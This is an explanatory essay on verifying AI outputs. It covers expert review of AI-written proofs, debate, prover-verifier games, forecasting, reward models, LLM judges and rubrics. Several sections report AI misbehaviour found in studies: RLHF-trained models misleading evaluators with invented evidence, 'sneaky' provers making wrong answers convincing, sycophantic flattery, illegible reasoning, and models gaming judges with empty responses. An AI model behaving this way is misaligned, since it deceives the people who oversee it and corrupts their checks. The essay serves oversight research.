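With the same underlying model, Veritas scored higher than seven other coding agents on all four benchmarks that run code or inspect results. On τ²-bench, it scored 0.79 and Claude Code, the runner-up, scored 0.73. That lead is weak evidence, because two runs of Claude Code differed by 0.08 and the developers had used the same tasks to design Veritas. The leads on two benchmarks the developers added later are more convincing: 0.47 against 0.39 on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and 0.55 against 0.47 on its science version. The advantage also depends on the model. The developers report results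 with GPT-5.6 Sol for three of the four benchmarks, and OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three.

The generated verifiers were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In a search, errors of this size would cause many correct attempts to be rejected and lower the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

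In one successful case, Veritas's verifier generated a good test for a program that had to locate damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, when the available data came only from an undamaged plate. An ordinary coding agent wrote a test that checked whether the program returned a point on the plate, so a placeholder that always returned the centre passed. The verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three points it chose, and required an answer within 3 centimetres each time. The placeholder failed this test, and the reference solution passed.

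Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the generated verifiers inside a self-improvement loop. They warn that real attempts may be harder to judge than the ones they used, most of which were constructed. Iyengar's results give a reason to take this warning seriously, because stronger models' mistakes are the most likely to pass a test.

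## Expert review, and ways to make hard checks manageable

Many outputs have no formal statement to prove and no test to run, so an expert has to read them. Proofs in ordinary language are the simplest case, because specialists who study one for long enough nearly always agree on whether it establishes its theorem. However, finding enough specialists with time to read the proofs is difficult.

### Reading a proof

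In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, about 74%. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years checking it, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it. Hales then turned to formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to The Indian Express.

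Referees catch serious errors. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a flaw that took him another year to repair. But specialists were willing to spend years on the proofs by Hales and Wiles because the results were famous. An ordinary paper gets a few readers, who rarely check every line and decide where to look closely partly from how the paper reads.

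AI systems have made that habit less reliable. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to write terribly about mathematics too, and that "AI has broken that signal". *K2-Horizon* (2026), which includes a benchmark for reviewing mathematical research, says that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. A referee who spends two days on each paper will therefore tend to miss more in the AI-written ones.

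In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own unpublished research. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own test, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged at least five of an internal model's attempts likely to be correct. It had initially believed the model's proof of problem 2 too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Much stronger models have since replaced these systems, but the episode still shows that reviewers can believe a wrong proof even when they have only ten to check.

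### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Eight months later there were 722 manuscripts to read. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published its results on 372 of them. Most of these had taken an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If a referee needed 40 hours for each manuscript, reading all 722 once would take about 16 years of full-time work.

Formal proofs reduced the amount of reading for only some results. By OpenAI's count, 300 of the 719 headline results that remained after the first withdrawals (about 42%) had a proof in Lean. For the other 58%, readers had only the written argument. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An OpenAI representative said that about half the results had been released without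 full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction from it. The company also revised 14 others to repair a proof, correct a statement or clarify a hypothesis. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. By the next day, people had found something to fix in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, but this isn't an error rate because nobody had read most of the others closely.

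The withdrawals also show how errors spread when papers in one batch depend on each other. Leech and colleagues describe a manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The manuscript's proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three arguments had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the final proof would have a 73% chance of being correct.

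Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. That could have been a false rejection, since a badly written proof can be valid. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got a reply calling it "a serious hallucination". Without an expert reading, we can't tell whether the manuscript or the model's review was mistaken.

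Liu (2026) provides more systematic evidence in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, which describes OSVerify, a checking system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's internal model had overlooked. It also found an error in a number theory proof while running on an older model, after 12 rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found nothing wrong. Liu is reporting on his own group's system, and 11 preprints cannot represent the whole release. Still, the number theory proof is an example of repeated checks all missing the same error.

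### What a favourable review covers

A referee who reports finding no errors may have rebuilt the whole argument or only followed its outline. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, tried to separate these cases for ten results that OpenAI had announced in August, all with Lean proofs. They sorted the findings of 18 reports into four kinds: confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, omitted steps that a reader could fill in, and checks too shallow to support a verdict. No confirmed error in a main result remained. But for one result, a reviewer found the analysis too compressed to check independently, so its written proof still counts as incompletely verified.

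One serious objection turned out to be a reviewing error. The manuscript gives a formula for the probability that an event fails, which it marks with a bar over the event's symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read the formula as the probability of success. The objection to that misread formula was plausible, and there may even have been a counterexample to it, but the paper did not contain that formula. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the review project they were auditing, so their overall verdict is not fully independent.

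They also describe a way to confirm a result without reading its proof. One of the August theorems states that a certain problem about grids of points is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). Another researcher then claimed the same for the much larger factor n^(1/8−ε). If the newer theorem is correct and uses the same definitions, it implies the older one, even if the older proof contains a mistake.

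A formal proof doesn't necessarily verify the paper published alongside it. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. The theorem may therefore be right even if the written argument is wrong.

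Five physicists used this separation to review OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically consistent. They checked that the formal statement matched the problem and relied on Lean to check the rest. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result on 10 November, although they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. This approach saves a lot of reading, but it requires a result that someone can state and prove formally.

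### When experts disagree about the standard

Even when a proof is correct, reviewers have to check things that Lean cannot, such as whether it credits earlier work. According to Scientific American, experts who read the August paper found that two of its most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them. Outside mathematics, reviewers also have to decide whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the question was worth asking, and they often disagree.

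NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, measured this disagreement in 2021 by sending 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them (Beygelzimer et al., 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Since the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions, committees that chose at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of this disagreement is about importance rather than correctness, but a system trained to satisfy one committee would still learn a standard that the next may not share.

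Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to review the papers the agents produced. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The reviewers understood the questions unusually well, but they had already chosen their own way of answering them, which may have made them less receptive to another. The study is a warning that working code does not amount to good research, but two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail.

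Replacing the experts with language models risks approving unsound proposals. *SoundnessBench*, a test built from research proposals, found that the models are too optimistic when they judge whether a proposal is sound. As with lenient tests, this does most harm when good proposals are rare. Chen and colleagues add that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. They also point out that even with a better verifier, someone must choose what deserves evaluation.

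Expert judgment is scarce even when experts agree. In June 2025, Tao thought that International Mathematical Olympiad problems were still too hard for AI to solve in real time. He cited the grading of long proofs during training as an obstacle: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level the following month. Three former medallists graded its proofs, but OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to use limited human judgment more efficiently.

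### Splitting a claim into parts

The oldest way to make a hard check manageable is to divide it. A reviewer breaks the claim into smaller ones, checks that together they imply the original, and then checks each one, splitting any that are still too hard.

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy by five points. The result depends on four smaller claims: the code implements the method described, the test questions were not in the training data, the old method received as much tuning as the new one, and the difference is larger than the variation between runs. Different people can check these claims, and none of them has to understand the whole project. But all four could be true and the report could still be wrong, for instance if the grading script marks blank answers as correct. Splitting up a check this way assumes that someone can write a complete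 list of parts, and that each part is easier to check than the whole.

Checking an argument step by step also changes the balance of errors. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a checker who misses 10% of false steps still has a 90% chance of catching it. But if the checker also wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, a completely sound 100-step argument has a 63% chance of drawing at least one objection. Someone therefore has to recheck every objection.

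Some of the best evidence that checking steps helps comes from competition mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps in model-written solutions and trained a model to predict the labels. When used to select from many attempts at each problem, this model picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether the final answer was right. The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different training data, but labelling steps also gave better results in a smaller controlled experiment. The problems had known answers, and the solutions were short enough to label completely.

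Some parts of a paper are easy enough to check across a whole field. In an audit described in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, researchers used AI to look for invented references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023. An invented reference is a clear fault, but a paper without any can still be wrong about everything else.

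Splitting works badly when an error lies in how the parts fit together. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each stage without having read the book, but only about 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of human ones. Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so that figure is out of date, but human checkers still face the same difficulty. A detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30, and someone who compares one passage with its summary has no reason to insist that the summary keep that detail.

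### Debate

In a debate, a method proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) in *AI safety via debate*, a second model looks for the weak part of an argument so that the judge doesn't have to. Two models defend opposing answers to a question, taking turns to make arguments and attack each other's. A judge who knows less than either model decides which has made the better case. Training rewards the winner, so if one model presents a 1,000-line proof with a mistake on line 612, the other has a reason to point to that line, and the judge only has to examine one step.

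In theory, debate lets a judge settle much harder questions. A judge with limited time who receives a single piece of evidence can settle questions in NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues show that the same judge, listening to two perfect debaters, can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes questions about who wins certain games, where the judge cannot examine every continuation but can follow the single line of play that the debaters choose.

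The central assumption of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the original experiment, a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate in a setting closer to real use. The debaters had read a story and the judges had not. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. However, the debaters could support their arguments with quotations that a computer had matched to the text, and judges in many disputes have no such verified evidence.

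Later results are more mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer alone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker model succeeds in overseeing a stronger one in four games, with a fixed gap in general ability. The overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and about 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate had by far the highest success rate of the four games, but 52% would still be poor for anything important.

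A more basic problem appeared when people tried the method among themselves. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments made up of many plausible steps, at least one of which must be false, although neither debater can tell which. The honest debater can say that the argument is wrong but can't point to the mistake. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a random guess has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The judge can't take this failure as proof that the argument is sound, but can't dismiss every long argument as a trick either, because honest experts also make long arguments. A dishonest debater can therefore win with little effort by creating a problem that its opponent would need enormous computing power to solve.

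*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate between two models, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim alone.

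The estimator no longer needs to find the false step. It can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so the argument isn't convincing. The prover can't easily overturn this verdict, because no single estimate is far off. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent.

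The main condition is stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. An honest prover whose argument needs all of its 1,000 true steps would also end up with 37%, and correcting one estimate from 99.9% to 100% would hardly help. The prover has to find a sturdier argument, such as one with several independent routes to the conclusion. Some true claims may have no such argument, and nobody knows how common they are among the questions people would want to use debate for. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the smallest questions right. If people share a mistaken belief about those, both debaters will learn to appeal to it.

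### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

The producer can also make checking easier by writing more clearly. For example, a programmer can choose a version of a program that is easy to prove correct. Training doesn't encourage this by default. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to answer school mathematics problems correctly and found that its written solutions became harder to follow. People checking them under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from less heavily trained models.

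To counter this, they trained a strong model together with a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns from problems with known answers to predict whether a solution is correct. The strong model is then trained in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". Both roles reward solutions that the verifier rates as correct, but the solutions must actually be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on these solutions, including the ones it misjudged, and the cycle repeats.

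Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful solutions, although training used only the small model's verdicts. This supports the method's main assumption that a solution a weak model can follow will also be easier for a person to follow.

In the same experiment, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, because the model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. The researchers knew which role the model was playing, but someone who receives a solution from a model with unknown aims doesn't. The helpful model's accuracy also improved less than that of a model trained only to get the right answer. The method needs an answer key during training, so anyone using it on an open research problem has to hope that a habit of clear writing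 learned on easy problems will carry over.

The loss of clarity extends beyond school mathematics. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Many produced reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable final answer. When he made models answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. A clear final explanation may therefore leave out some of the work that produced the answer. This is acceptable if the explanation is a complete argument in itself, as a proof is, but less so for a medical or business recommendation, where a reviewer would also want to know what the model had considered.

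### Waiting for the outcome

Reviewers can check some claims by waiting to see what happens instead of judging the argument for them. The outcome doesn't depend on how well written or persuasive the forecast was, so it can correct errors that a whole panel of experts shares.

Expert ratings of research ideas can change once the ideas are carried out. In a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), more than 100 researchers in language technology wrote or reviewed ideas, and the reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than those from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying them out. Reviewers then read the finished papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas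 lost their lead. The first reviewers had judged how promising the ideas looked. Finding out which ones led anywhere took months of work, and reviewers still had to judge the results.

In medicine, waiting for patients' outcomes can reverse the judgment of a treatment. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them. Echt and colleagues (1991) report on a trial that compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Without the placebo group, a doctor who saw 8% of treated patients die could not have known that the figure could have been 3.5%.

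A single outcome usually provides little information. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, that favours the first forecaster by odds of only 4 to 3. Telling apart two forecasters who are right 75% and 70% of the time takes roughly 600 resolved questions each if the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If both make 600 predictions about different companies' sales and a recession follows, the results will largely reflect whether each forecaster expected a recession.

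Forecasts do have a great advantage as training material, because a question that has been resolved once can be used to grade any number of new attempts. This works because a forecast about the weather or an election in another country hardly ever changes the result. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model this way on questions from a prediction market. It matched or beat the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and its stated probabilities were much closer than o1's to how often events happened.

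But the model must not already know the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it can leak. For example, a search restricted to old web pages may return one that its owner has since updated. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If every question in a set has already been resolved, and one asks whether a company will fail before 2040, the company must have failed, because otherwise the question would still be open. Using only questions about events after the model's training data ended avoids much of this, but limits the supply. The shortage is worst for long-range forecasts, because a five-year forecast by a model trained on data up to last year cannot be checked yet.

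Advice and treatments are harder to check than forecasts, because the outcome depends on what the model recommends. Records of patients who took one drug cannot show what would have happened if they had taken another. The heart trial also included a third drug, moricizine. When the investigators stopped the first two drugs in 1989, they still did not know whether moricizine was safe. They continued testing it in new patients and stopped in 1991, after more people had died in the first two weeks on moricizine than on the placebo.

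## Proxy checks: approval, learned judges, rubrics and self-agreement

In the heart trial, a steadier heartbeat was a poor proxy for survival. People who build AI systems also rely on proxies when a proper check is too slow or expensive. The usual ones are a person's approval, a learned judge, a list of narrow criteria, and a model's agreement with itself.

### Human approval

Approval measures whether a person thinks an output is good. It is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs and train the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Approval tracks correctness as long as the raters can recognise a correct answer in the time they have. Otherwise, they have to judge the answer by how it looks.

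People like to hear that they are right, which distorts their ratings of AI outputs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic preference data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

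Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on approval makes people worse at judging its outputs. They trained small language models on two tasks. The first was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the second was to write a program. The rewards imitated human approval. For the story questions, they came from models trained on human judgments. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

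People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes for each program. Accuracy barely improved, but approval rose, and people accepted many more wrong outputs:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
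|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the later outputs as the earlier ones. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

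The evidence from the story results is now much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so the reward could not measure whether an answer was correct, and the model could not learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

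In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team says that cutting inputs short is common, and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long document. Some raters do work that way. But a developer who noticed that neither the model nor the reward was given the evidence would normally fix the problem, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-run training.

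The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be surprised if this truncation explained most of the effect. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models that training had made more persuasive, though ordinary RLHF may not usually produce such models.

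Approval also depends on when people give it. In an experiment described in *RLHS* (2025), people shopped with a model's advice and could later keep or return what they had bought. Their satisfaction with an RLHF-trained model fell significantly once they learned how their purchases had turned out. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of responses received the top rating after RLHF, but that in a shopping test the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Collecting ratings after people know the outcome removes some of this error but takes longer.

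### Reward models

Asking people about every output is too slow for training, so developers usually fit a reward model that predicts what people would prefer. Raters see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the standard fitting method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

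probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so only the differences between scores matter, and a score of 3 doesn't mean that a response is correct or even acceptable. Suppose both responses to a question are wrong, and 60% of raters prefer the more confident one. A reward model that fits those choices will score the confident response about 0.4 higher, and nothing in the data will show that both are wrong.

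A reward model can therefore fail by mispredicting people's judgments or by correctly predicting judgments that are mistaken. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment helps to separate these failures, even though its reward was a simple rule. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. By this measure, the rule predicted the evaluators' verdicts well, even though those verdicts were a poor guide to whether the programs worked.

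### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the request, one or two responses and some instructions, and asked for a score or a choice. It needs no further training, is quick to set up and works for almost any task, but its verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality.

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which response comes first, and length bias if it favours the longer response even when the extra text adds nothing. Swapping the labels on the options can also change a judge's verdict, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists self-preference, in which a model favours its own text, among the biases that researchers have found repeatedly.

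Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge may prefer its own text for being better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. One way around this is to use questions with known answers and look only at pairs in which the judge's answer is wrong and the other is right. Every vote for its own answer is then a mistake, and one can compare how often other judges make the same mistake. Even then, favouritism may not be the cause, because a model that got a question wrong may repeat the error when it grades the answer. Either way, the judge is worst at catching the errors that models like it tend to make.

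The largest recent comparison comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, records which of two responses human experts preferred. Another, JudgeBench, has 350 items for which one response is objectively correct. To measure position bias, they showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. The table gives their results for seven of the judges:

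| Judge | Agreement with human preferences (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correct answers (JudgeBench) | Choices of the favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |
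| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

The 21 judges score almost the same on agreement with human preferences but differ widely on correctness, where the best are right about 96% of the time and the worst do little better than the 50% expected from guessing. After correction for chance, Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. Someone who chose it for its MT-Bench rank and then used it to grade mathematics would be using one of the study's worst judges of correctness.

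Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, because 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's κ of only about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that difference, since 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.7 if either response is equally likely to win. The raw figure excludes pairs that the human experts called a tie, and κ probably includes them, which would lower it further.

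A judge's consistency is also a poor sign of its quality. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95, yet both had a strong position bias. Swapping the order of the responses reveals this bias, which repeating the question in the same order cannot do. A common precaution is to count a win only when the same response wins in both orders.

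In contrast to studies from 2023, Norman and colleagues found length bias close to zero in all 21 judges. However, they used a single set of judging instructions and measured the correlation between length and verdict without holding quality constant.

### Answers with nothing in them

A language model judge can accept responses that contain no answer, even when it has the correct answer to compare with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While they were training a model with such a judge, the model's responses shrank to phrases such as "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge was marking as correct.

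They then tried ten such responses, including a single blank space and a colon, on questions from five datasets. All of these responses are wrong, so the share that a judge accepts is its false-accept rate. On average, GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4%, and the open model Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. A judge's rate can be much higher for a particular response and dataset. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time.

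These judges agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, with a κ of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B. Both would have passed a validation on typical answers, because typical answers are never blank. But a search or training process can end up producing the unusual outputs that the validation left out.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, worked much better for mathematics. On a set of school problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question works out its own answer and compares that with the key. Removing the question helps less when the judge needs it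 for context. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Retraining helped most: Zhao, Liu and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and still agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. The judges they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not have this weakness. But this kind of retraining fixes a fault that someone has already found, and provides much less assurance about responses that are wrong in ways nobody thought to include in the training data.

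### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. Lambert notes that scoring an explanation of opportunity cost means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The questions in a rubric for the same task might be whether the response defines opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up, whether it includes an example, and whether the example names the alternative. A person or a model answers each question yes or no, and a rule combines the answers into a score.

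A rubric makes the verdict easier to inspect, because two graders who disagree can see which criterion they disagree about. An expert can also write the criteria once for a model to apply thousands of times. Chen and colleagues report that model-written rubrics are approaching the quality of expert ones.

Narrow questions are easier to answer correctly, but errors accumulate over many of them. If a judge is right about each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. This matters a lot if a response has to pass every criterion, but little if the score is a total, because one mistake then changes the score by only a tenth.

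A total score can hide a serious error. Medical advice that meets nine of ten criteria but recommends a dangerous dose could score 90%. A response can also satisfy the whole rubric and still contain a false statement that no criterion covers. For example, the explanation of opportunity cost could meet all three criteria above but get the economics of taxation wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* that rubrics generated by models can leave out criteria, merge separate ones, or count the same quality twice.

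Xu and colleagues test each rubric-based verifier before using it. They damage one property of a response, for example by leaving out required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material, and check whether the verifier scores the original higher. They then rank verifiers by their worst result across the types of damage instead of their average. Suppose one verifier scores the original higher 95%, 95% and 55% of the time for three types of damage, and another does so 80%, 78% and 75% of the time. The first has the higher average, but Xu and colleagues would choose the second, because the first would be little better than chance if most of the responses it scored had the third kind of fault.

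The chosen verifier identified one weakness in each draft, guided a revision, and selected which version to return. On six open-ended benchmarks, the final answers won 59% of comparisons with the same small model's unaided answers, where 50% would mean no improvement. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. These gains are modest and came mostly from the revisions, with less from choosing a better verifier.

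### A second check on reported faults

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a rubric to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Its verifier describes any faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained the verifier to match scores from human experts.

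A verifier can correctly give a flawed proof 0 while describing a fault that isn't there, so matching the score is not enough. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to read the verifier's report and judge whether the faults are real and justify the score. Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, because the report shows where to look. The second model's verdict became part of the verifier's reward, so inventing faults lowered that reward.

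An invented example shows how such a second check changes the error rates. Suppose the verifier objects to 20 of 100 sound proofs and 70 of 100 flawed ones. If the second check dismisses 90% of the false objections and 5% of the real ones, objections remain against 2 sound proofs and about 66 flawed ones. The false-reject rate falls from 20% to 2%, while the false-accept rate rises from 30% to about 34%.

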